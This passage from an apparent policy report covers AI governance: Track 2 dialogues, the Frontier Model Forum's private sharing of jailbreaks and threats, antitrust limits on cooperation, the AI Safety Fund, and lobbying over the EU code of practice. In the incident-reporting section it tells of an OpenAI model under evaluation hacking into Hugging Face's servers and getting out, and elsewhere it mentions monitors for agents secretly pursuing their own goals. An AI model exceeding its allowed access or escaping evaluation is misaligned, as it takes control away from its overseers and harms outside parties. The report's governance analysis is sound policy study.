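Publishing the guest list, the funders and the questions would not reveal who said what. The Congressional Program publishes most of this, and senior politicians and executives still attend. Some participants have a good reason to hide even their presence. A Chinese scholar at a Track 2 meeting could get into trouble at home if relations with the US worsened. Guests at a lunch with OpenAI in Berlin seem to have less reason to need the same protection, especially if they worked for the government.

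### Has any dialogue changed a policy?

There seems to be no clear public case of one of these dialogues changing a law or a company's policy, though this does not prove that none did. Showing such an effect would require knowing what an official or company intended beforehand, what they heard at the meeting and why they then changed course, and confidentiality usually hides what they heard.

The Forum for Cooperation on AI published a report with 15 recommendations in October 2021, after nine dialogues. According to Brookings, Nadine Dorries, the UK's digital secretary, called the report "excellent" and a helpful step towards international cooperation. Her praise came at a launch event and does not show that the UK adopted any of the recommendations.

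Signed papers are easier to follow than off-the-record discussions. In 2026 Aspen Digital published an article by four Comcast employees about AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. They argued that AI developers should not decide alone who gets early access to such models, and proposed public rules that would favour organisations whose failure would endanger security, the economy or public safety. Comcast would have a strong claim under those rules, since about half of US broadband traffic crosses its network.

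On 12 June 2026 one of the four, Elizabeth Chernow, made the same case in Washington at the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026). She welcomed a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would give early access to federal agencies and open-source software maintainers. The bill did not yet include everything Comcast wanted, however, and she said that operators of critical infrastructure needed early access too.

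Obernolte was also among the House members Aspen invited to a conference in Spain in 2025. The invitation does not establish that the conference influenced his bill, since he may not have attended and had already worked on AI policy for years. The Comcast proposal is easier to trace because it lists its authors and their employer.

A more promising candidate for Track 2 influence is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had discussed the dangers of AI and escalation, so it may have helped both governments understand each other's concerns. However, the two governments had also held official talks on AI in Geneva that May, and neither needed outside experts to persuade it to keep control of its own nuclear weapons.

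## How the Frontier Model Forum shares information and produces guidance

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of six AI companies. Its members warn one another privately about dangers in their models, and the Forum publishes more general guidance for everyone else. The warnings are confidential because their technical details could help an attacker, whereas confidentiality in an off-the-record dialogue mostly protects the speakers.

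### What the companies agreed to share

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all six members had signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out its scope, according to the announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary, so a company that finds a problem can apparently choose not to report it.

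The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability is a flaw in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A threat is an attempt to break into a model or manipulate it. For example, a company might warn the others about a hacking group and its methods. A capability of concern is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack.

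This leaves out many concerns people have about AI. For example, a company that discovered its model was discriminating against job applicants would probably have to raise it elsewhere.

The companies also restricted what a recipient may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including testing models and improving safeguards. A company could use a rival's warning to fix its own model but not to make its product more attractive. That limit may be hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget what they have read about a rival's model.

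The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that, in the first year of sharing, the Forum wrote rules for the exchanges and built a secure system for them. Members shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws. They also used the channel to develop guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. They developed datasets there too, for testing how models respond to these prompts.

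The update doesn't say how many warnings the companies exchanged or how many flaws they fixed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had found it unclear how the agreement was implemented and used. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also noted that the public knew little about how it worked. The Forum has since described the kinds of material its members exchange, but outsiders still can't tell how often they send one another warnings.

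The members' own policies don't show how much information they actually share. Amazon promises in its safety framework to share threat patterns through the Forum and, "where appropriate", responses to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 75% for sharing information with its peers and governments, but that score was based only on Amazon's written commitments.

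### What happens to a warning

Suppose a researcher at one of the six companies finds a way around her model's safeguards and suspects it would work on other companies' models too. The Forum has published little about its procedures, so parts of what follows are inference.

Her company's security team would confirm the flaw and start fixing it. Someone, probably a lawyer, would check that the agreement covered it and remove anything from the report that exposed trade secrets or product plans. The company would then send the report through the Forum's private channel. The other five could test their own models and repair any with the same weakness, ideally before an attacker found it. They might also tell the first company which repairs had worked.

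No government would have learned of the flaw by this point. As of May 2026, the Forum had only tested sharing among its members, though it was exploring ways to include governments. The researcher's company could tell an agency separately, since many developers have voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI.

Academics and civil-society groups would learn of the flaw only if a company or the Forum published something about it. The Forum might eventually issue general advice that drew on the case without mentioning it. A university researcher who found the same flaw independently would have no way to check whether the companies already knew.

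Other AI developers would not know either. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the Forum's members do not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any start-up. An attacker could therefore still use a method against non-members that all six members had blocked. The Forum plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

These companies were cooperating before they signed the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI reported on people who had misused its models, the Forum alerted researchers at the other members. A private channel is more useful for an unpublished flaw, particularly one with no known fix.

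### When someone has to tell a regulator

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, since people often use the terms interchangeably. A company might have to report an incident to a regulator, for example, if an attacker used a flaw in its AI system to cause serious harm.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
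|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually before harm occurs | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Actors | Companies, researchers and governments | Companies, regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |

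In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model undergoing evaluation hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Here, incident response would be cutting off the model's access, and incident reporting would be telling a regulator by a deadline. Information sharing would be explaining to Google how the model got out, so that Google can check its own tests.

Reporting is usually the only one of these that a company must do for an outside authority. Signatories of the EU code of practice must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Forum has not announced any deadlines for its own channel.

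The Forum argues that voluntary sharing should not trigger a duty to report. If a company had to notify a regulator whenever it told its rivals about a near miss, it would probably tell its rivals less. The Forum also warns that broad definitions of an "incident" would produce so many reports that regulators could overlook the serious ones.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they also serve the companies' interests. Near misses can show that an accident is becoming more likely, and under this arrangement regulators might not hear about them until after it happens. The Forum's brief describes information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and by that description its members-only channel is incomplete.

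### Why competitors need legal advice before they talk

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without asking whether the companies had a good reason. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The federal government, state attorneys general and private companies can bring cases.

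A warning about a capability of concern can reveal much more commercial information than a warning about a jailbreak. If Google told OpenAI that a model due in March could carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, OpenAI would also learn the release date and something about how good a competing product is. OpenAI might then change its own plans, and a court could suspect the two companies of coordinating. Google could reduce that risk by describing the danger and how to test for it without giving the release date.

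The companies must also guard their trade secrets, which the law generally protects only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A detailed account of a flaw might reveal how a company trains its models or detects misuse. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

Legal risk rises when companies go from exchanging warnings to deciding together what to do about them. Felstead examines a proposal under which developers would pause work on similar models after one model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. A company that paused on its own would face little risk. But if the companies signed a contract to pause together, a court might treat it as an illegal limit on output. An independent auditor using objective tests could make the arrangement easier to defend. If a law required the pause, the companies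 would not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

This has already affected the Forum's work on distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. US developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on an industrial scale, in breach of the developers' terms of service. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

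Two months later Meserole told a House subcommittee that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. One company may recognise a suspicious customer that another has never noticed, but if they agreed to cut that customer off, it could look like an illegal boycott.

### What Meserole asked of Congress

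Meserole told the subcommittee on 4 June 2026 about the Forum's legal difficulties and asked for clearer antitrust guidance and clarity on export controls. Export controls matter because sending technical information to a foreign national can count as an export, and AI companies employ researchers from many countries.

In his written evidence, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole also asked how agencies would treat sensitive information that companies volunteered, and when the public might see it. A company will hesitate to describe an unfixed flaw to an official if a competitor could later obtain the document. But journalists and campaigners use public records requests to find out what governments know. Meserole asked for clarity rather than secrecy, but if Congress responded with a broad exemption from these requests, civil society would lose one of its few ways of learning about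 these exchanges.

He recommended that channels focus on information people can act on rather than collect as much as possible. He also advised building on existing channels, but this advice was not neutral because he runs one of them.

The legal uncertainty he described had grown in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to Just Security, in-house lawyers could not confidently let a researcher contact her counterpart at another company, and getting an opinion from the agencies often took months. The article recommends following the example of cybersecurity. In 2014, the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress passed a law protecting such sharing the next year.

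On 23 July 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced a similar bill for AI, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information about listed dangers, including distillation by certain foreign countries and help with making biological weapons. It would also allow companies to delay models jointly if they notified the Justice Department first. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed danger. The Just Security article supports the bill, but its authors had developed an earlier proposal on the subject, and their organisation had advised the bill's sponsors.

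The idea of joint delays soon drew more attention than the more modest case for sharing warnings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate slower development. Days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Senators had tried earlier that year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

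Antitrust specialists were sceptical too. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many would have welcomed guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected professional engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

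Different kinds of cooperation on safety may therefore raise different legal problems. The Forum's members exchanged jailbreaks for almost a year before they reported on it, without any new law, so existing rules seem to allow simple warnings. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argued that companies had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested, and mentioned several existing routes. An agreement to hold back a product is much harder to defend. Antitrust law may also be a convenient explanation for silence, since a company has commercial reasons not to help its rivals.

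In October 2026, lawmakers from both parties proposed federal guidance on distillation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The bill relies on NIST for this guidance, which has technical expertise but does not enforce antitrust law. The guidance may therefore help companies recognise distillation without clarifying how far antitrust law lets them cooperate against it.

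### Briefs, reports and workshops

Between October 2023 and July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, which anyone can read. The first brief explained red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Later briefs covered the security of AI agents, tests in several languages, and whether developers can monitor a model's written reasoning.

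Four of the five technical reports, published between April and August 2025, cover frontier safety frameworks, in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. These four discuss testing, risk thresholds, safeguards and assessments by outside organisations. The fifth, published in February 2026, covers advanced cyber risks.

Some of the advice is practical enough for a small company to use. An AI agent is riskier if it can read private data, encounter material from untrusted sources and communicate with the outside world. Meserole told Congress that one precaution was never to give a single agent all three abilities, although this would make the agent less useful.

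The working group on biological risks, which includes outside specialists, holds bi-monthly meetings that informed three of the briefs. One, published in May 2025, describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for more testing or stronger safeguards.

The outside specialists can advise on such a threshold, but the companies have more influence over where it is set. At a meeting during the 2025 UN General Assembly, Meserole described how the Forum consulted its members to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, according to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM. A biologist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but deciding how much help is too much is partly a political judgement, and the people who would bear the risk are not represented in the Forum.

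Members do not have to follow the guidance, but it could become more influential because the Forum also contributes to formal standards, which regulators or customers sometimes require companies to meet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also supports outside research through the $12 million AI Safety Fund. The first round of grants, which began in April 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients. They worked on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and ways to detect deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

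The AI Safety Fund awarded 11 grants in its second round, in November 2025, averaging about $470,000 each. It had received more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research won a grant to build monitors that detect AI agents secretly pursuing goals of their own. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and the University of Toronto is studying how groups of AI agents respond to sanctions.

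Some of the results are less widely available than SecureBio's virology test. Nemesys Insights used a grant to write roughly 1,000 prompts for checking whether a model would help someone misuse bacteria. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum was still reviewing whether publishing them would be dangerous.

When the Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund, the Frontier Model Forum described the institute as the fund's "independent administrator" in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian closed in 2025, and the Forum has since run the fund directly, without an independent administrator.

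The second round is an imperfect test of the new arrangement because the fund had invited proposals in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge. The Forum chose to spend the remaining money, less than $3 million, on narrow projects addressing urgent obstacles to safety research. Those grants will better show how independent the Forum is, since it can choose both the subjects and the recipients.

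### What outsiders gain

Governments, academics and civil society can use the Forum's guidance and some of the research it funds without joining or paying. They cannot inspect the private channel, so they have to rely on the companies' claims that it has made models safer.

The Forum withholds details because they could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* says that publications about AI and cyber threats can create serious security risks, so experts review them before release. This reasoning is persuasive for a working jailbreak, because people with no particular skill could copy it if the Forum published it before every developer had fixed it.

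In March 2025 the Forum's members proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those to publish, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. The Forum could take the same approach to the channel, publishing the number of warnings each year and how long members typically took to fix a flaw, without describing any warning or flaw. Even totals carry some risk in a group of six, because a report that one serious flaw remained unfixed would encourage attackers to look for it. The Forum could avoid this by publishing the figures a year late.

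Government officials probably need more than totals. Meserole told Congress that policymakers knew relatively little about how quickly AI's cyber abilities were improving, and that the latest models should not have been a surprise. He pointed out that researchers had publicly forecast in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% a year later, and leading models then scored around 80%. But three years after the Forum's founders promised secure ways to share information with governments, its own channel for reporting dangerous capabilities still included no governments.

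Some researchers would prefer a new body. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends one modelled on the information sharing and analysis centres that banks and other industries use to share warnings about cyberattacks. The new body would remove identifying details from incident reports and have clear governance and transparent decision-making. *AI Integrity* (2026) criticises the Forum's agreement for lacking government participation and adequate legal protection. The centre it proposes would include AI developers, data-centre operators and US national security agencies, but no civil-society groups.

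## Writing guidance and codes with many parties

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies control what it publishes. When companies, governments and civil society write a text together, the host usually decides its scope, sorts participants into working groups, circulates drafts and collects comments. The comments conflict, so someone has to choose between them before publication. A thousand people may take part, but only a dozen or so draft the text.

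The main example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so they had a strong interest in its wording.

### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

The AI Act describes companies' duties in broad terms. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale threats to areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It does not specify which risks to test for or who should do the testing. European standards bodies are working on these details, which could take up to three years, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), and the code provides guidance until they finish.

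The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, organised the drafting. In July 2024 it invited organisations to take part, asked what the code should contain, and received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening meeting on 30 September. By the end, the office had counted more than 1,400 stakeholders and 1,600 responses to the drafts, according to its closing letter, republished in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

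Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance within companies. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and required that they have no financial interest in the outcome. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. The 13 experts wrote the drafts, and participants commented on them in meetings or in writing.

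| Text | Published | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | No further round |

The chairs received 354 responses to the first draft and published the second only three weeks after comments closed, but they still finished the code ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they admitted that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not worked on them yet. A participant whose suggestion was missing therefore could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it. But the chairs did add notes to many of the commitments explaining what they had changed and which groups had asked for it.

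The Commission had limited formal control over the wording. Once the chairs had finished, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to decide whether the code was adequate. When a member of the European Parliament complained that the code excused companies from some of the energy records the AI Act requires, the Commission replied that it could judge the code only as a whole. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026), the ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to clarify that position.

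The Commission could still influence the text in other ways. It had chosen the authors, and the AI Office gave them legal advice throughout. In the second draft, the office inserted a note suggesting that the list of systemic risks might be better placed in guidelines that it would write without the chairs.

### Outside testing before release

One dispute was over whether outsiders should test a model before its release. A company's own staff know the model best, but their employer wants to sell it.

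In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs proposed that companies ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or another evaluator. They qualified the general commitment with "as appropriate" but listed no specific exceptions. They also asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary and who would be competent to do it.

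Companies replied that there were too few qualified evaluators. They also feared that they would, in effect, need an outside tester's approval before releasing a model. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing. In the second draft the chairs reported both positions and offered a compromise. For each systemic risk, a company would need an outside assessment if it could not show that its model was no more dangerous than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A company that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

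Suppose a company wanted to release a cheaper version of a model it already sold in Europe. It could argue that the new version added no risk and test it internally. If the new version was much better at breaking into computer networks, the company would have to look for an outside assessor for that risk, though perhaps not for the others. It would not have to follow the assessor's advice, but it would have to record any disagreement in a report to the AI Office, due only when the model was released.

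The third draft still called for outside experts, according to techUK (2025), a British industry association. Industry bodies continued to object, and the law firm Slaughter and May noted that some called the assessments "burdensome". Some critics wanted the code to make outside assessment optional and encourage it in certain cases.

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) keeps outside evaluation as the normal rule, with two exceptions. A company can go without it if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Torchio and Goodger thought outside assessment might become the norm despite the first exception, because companies want their new models to stand out. A company that had advertised a breakthrough would struggle to persuade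 the AI Office that little had changed.

Supporters of mandatory testing kept the requirement, while the companies got exceptions and avoided a system of prior approval. The companies won most of these concessions between the first and second drafts, in November and December 2024, and their later lobbying seems to have changed little in the basic arrangement. The concession on the timing of reports may prove more valuable to them. Companies need not send regulators a full report until release, and Torchio and Goodger warned that regulators might therefore learn of a dangerous new ability too late.

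### How discrimination left the list

Companies did better on discrimination. In the first draft, the chairs listed six risks that every provider of a highly capable model would have to treat as systemic, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft kept it among five mandatory risks, though Torchio and Goodger describe it as already optional at this stage. That draft also added a weaker list of "additional risks for consideration", such as privacy violations.

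Google and Microsoft then argued, in lobbying papers to EU governments, that assessing the risk of discrimination should become optional. They used identical wording, according to *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and its German counterpart, LobbyControl. The third draft made the change, requiring a company to examine the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

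The chairs said that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, including data protection law, were better suited to such risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, disputed this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that existing laws would not deal with the risks to fundamental rights from general-purpose models unless the code contained specific protections.

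The final code requires companies to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It has no optional list, but companies must also consider whether other risks are systemic, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination is not one of the four, and Torchio and Goodger want the next revision to add it.

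The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or that both copied from a common source such as a trade association. It does not prove that they persuaded the chairs, who had a respectable legal argument. Discrimination often depends on how someone uses a model, for instance to sort job applications, and the AI Act has separate rules for such uses. Still, the two companies got the result they had asked for, over civil society's objections.

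### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation in April 2025, drawing on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. Their main complaint was that companies developing AI models had much better access to the chairs than anyone else. These companies could attend dedicated workshops with the code's drafters. Fifteen of the companies invited, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Some 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the investigators' sources, never received the minutes they had been promised.

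Civil-society groups mostly took part in large online meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, but they could react with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

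Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, said officials told the groups there that only minor changes were still possible.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's web page on the drafting process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which says model providers were invited to dedicated workshops in addition to the general meetings.

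A better defence on the same page is that the code is for these companies. They are also the most likely to know whether a proposed test is practical. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Those stakeholders far outnumbered developers, but participants did not vote on the text, so numbers mattered less than time with the people writing it.

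The investigators also criticised Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, a consultancy that works with several AI developers. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank that co-founded the Forum for Cooperation on AI, had Apple, Google and Meta among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, which could matter a great deal because the chairs had three weeks to deal with 354 responses.

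Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. The investigators did not identify any summary that the consultants had distorted.

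After the third draft, the chairs worked on the final version behind closed doors. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. Torchio and Goodger thought the Commission had mostly managed the drafting skilfully, but experts in the working groups told them that the process had become much less transparent around the time of the third draft. They also noted that the final text dropped the whistleblower protections found in earlier drafts. Participants were given no later draft, so they could not notice this change and object before the text was final.

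Outsiders still have difficulty checking how comments affected the text. In December 2025 Mateus Carvalho, a researcher studying civil society's part in the process, asked the Commission for participant lists and feedback. Two months later the Commission asked him to limit his request to 15 documents, according to their correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents. He replied that this was too few for useful research and asked for almost 1,000 feedback forms. The Commission later sent several replies with attachments, but a researcher should not need months of correspondence to find out who commented on a public code.

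### Why companies said the code asked too much

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper. Google and Microsoft also argued that the requirements went beyond the AI Act and would hold back innovation. In April 2025, the US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code.

A code meant to help companies follow a law should not create new duties, so the objection was serious. But the AI Act is vague on purpose, and almost any specific test or deadline goes beyond its words, so the chairs could not have written a useful code without adding detail.

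The companies fought hardest over copyright. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that their resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The second draft would have required companies to check whether datasets they obtained from others respected copyright. Google and Microsoft complained that such measures would force them to prove their innocence. The third draft only required companies to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the datasets.

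The companies' strongest bargaining point was that they might not sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would refuse to sign unless the chairs made significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil-society representative told the investigators that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke". The chairs therefore had to write a code the companies would accept, even though no company had a formal veto.

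Civil-society groups could threaten to leave too, but the code would have had the same legal effect without them. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others worried that their presence made the process look more legitimate than it was, but stayed because they expected a weaker text if they left.

### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatories on 1 August 2025. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has since changed and now contains 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), IBM and the French developer Mistral AI.

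The sixth member, Meta, refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's AI company, which the Commission lists as xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act and work out for itself how to demonstrate that it does. For signatories, the European Commission (2025) promised to focus on whether they were following the code, which makes enforcement more predictable and reduces paperwork. However, the chairs wrote in their drafts that following the code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

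The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. A phrase such as "similarly safe" leaves a lot to interpretation, and the taskforce will let companies discuss its meaning directly with their regulator. Civil-society groups cannot sign the code, so they will probably have less influence on its interpretation than they had on its wording.

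### The Partnership on AI's deployment guidance

The Partnership on AI wrote its guidance on releasing foundation models, the large models on which developers build many other products, when there was no law to interpret. Its staff developed the first version with a working group from industry, civil society and academia, and more than 40 organisations contributed. The Partnership published this version for public comment on 24 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit.

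A developer using the guidance selects its type of model and release plan, and receives a list of recommended practices. For frontier models, the Partnership advised developers to start with gradual releases and restricted access, and to consider open release only once they were confident they could manage the risks.

In 2024 the Partnership followed this with advice on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The advice also covered other companies, such as those that host or adapt the models. The Partnership does not seem to have published a complete second version of the original guidance.

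There is little public evidence that developers have used the Partnership's guidance. Some release models gradually, but OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019, four years before the guidance existed. The Partnership asked organisations that endorsed its earlier framework on AI-generated media to write case studies about applying it. Similar case studies from model developers would show whether any had delayed or restricted a release because of the guidance.

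Disagreements were probably also easier to settle than in Brussels. A company that disliked a recommendation could ignore it, so it had little reason to spend months fighting over the wording. This made the guidance easier to finish but left the Partnership with less influence.

### The US consortium's working groups

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium organised its members into five working groups on risk management for generative AI, AI-generated content, capability testing, red teaming, and safety and security. Members could contribute expertise, but NIST's staff wrote the government's guidance.

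In July 2024, for example, the institute published draft guidelines on preventing people from misusing powerful models and invited comments from anyone, including people outside the consortium. It issued a revised draft in January 2025. The government publishes comments on such drafts online, so a reader can compare what a company asked for with what changed. Discussions inside the working groups were not public, so a member that argued its case there would have left much less of a public record.

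Government employees wrote NIST's guidance, whereas the chairs of the EU's code were independent experts who could not be told to change a passage. This mattered after the 2024 US election, when the new administration changed the priorities of NIST's consortium without needing its members' agreement. A European government that disliked the code could have argued against it in the AI Board, but could not have rewritten it.

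### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. Reviewers from AI companies and civil-society groups commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers had the final say.

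The report summarises scientific evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so a company has less to lose from it than from the EU code. A reviewer from an AI developer could point out that a passage on safety testing was out of date, and the writers would have good reason to listen. If the same reviewer objected to an accurate but embarrassing finding, the writers could keep the finding. The report names its reviewers but does not publish their comments, so readers have to trust the writers to tell the two kinds of objection apart.

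The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, publishes reviewers' comments along with its authors' replies. Governments must also approve its summaries line by line, which gives them a veto over the wording. Bengio's panel has no such veto over the AI report. That report could publish reviewers' comments and the replies to them without requiring governments to approve its wording.

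### Four ways of holding the pen

| Text | Who drafts | Who can block it | Are comments published? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | The Commission and AI Board can reject the whole code | Not routinely | Signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Partnership on AI guidance | Staff, with a working group | The Partnership | Apparently not | None |
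| US guidance informed by the consortium | NIST staff | The US government | Yes for public drafts, no for working groups | None by itself |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Chair and writers | No outside reviewer | No | None |

Of the four, only the EU code has a direct legal effect. It also attracted by far the most lobbying, while no government is known to have sent a letter of protest about the Partnership's guidance. People drafting a text with legal force need more protection from private pressure, and publishing every comment and the minutes of every company workshop would provide some at little expense. NIST already publishes comments on its voluntary guidance.

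## Summits and the UN dialogue

The EU code took most of a year to write. An international AI summit lasts a few days at most, so officials have to settle many of the results before it begins.

### How a summit produces results

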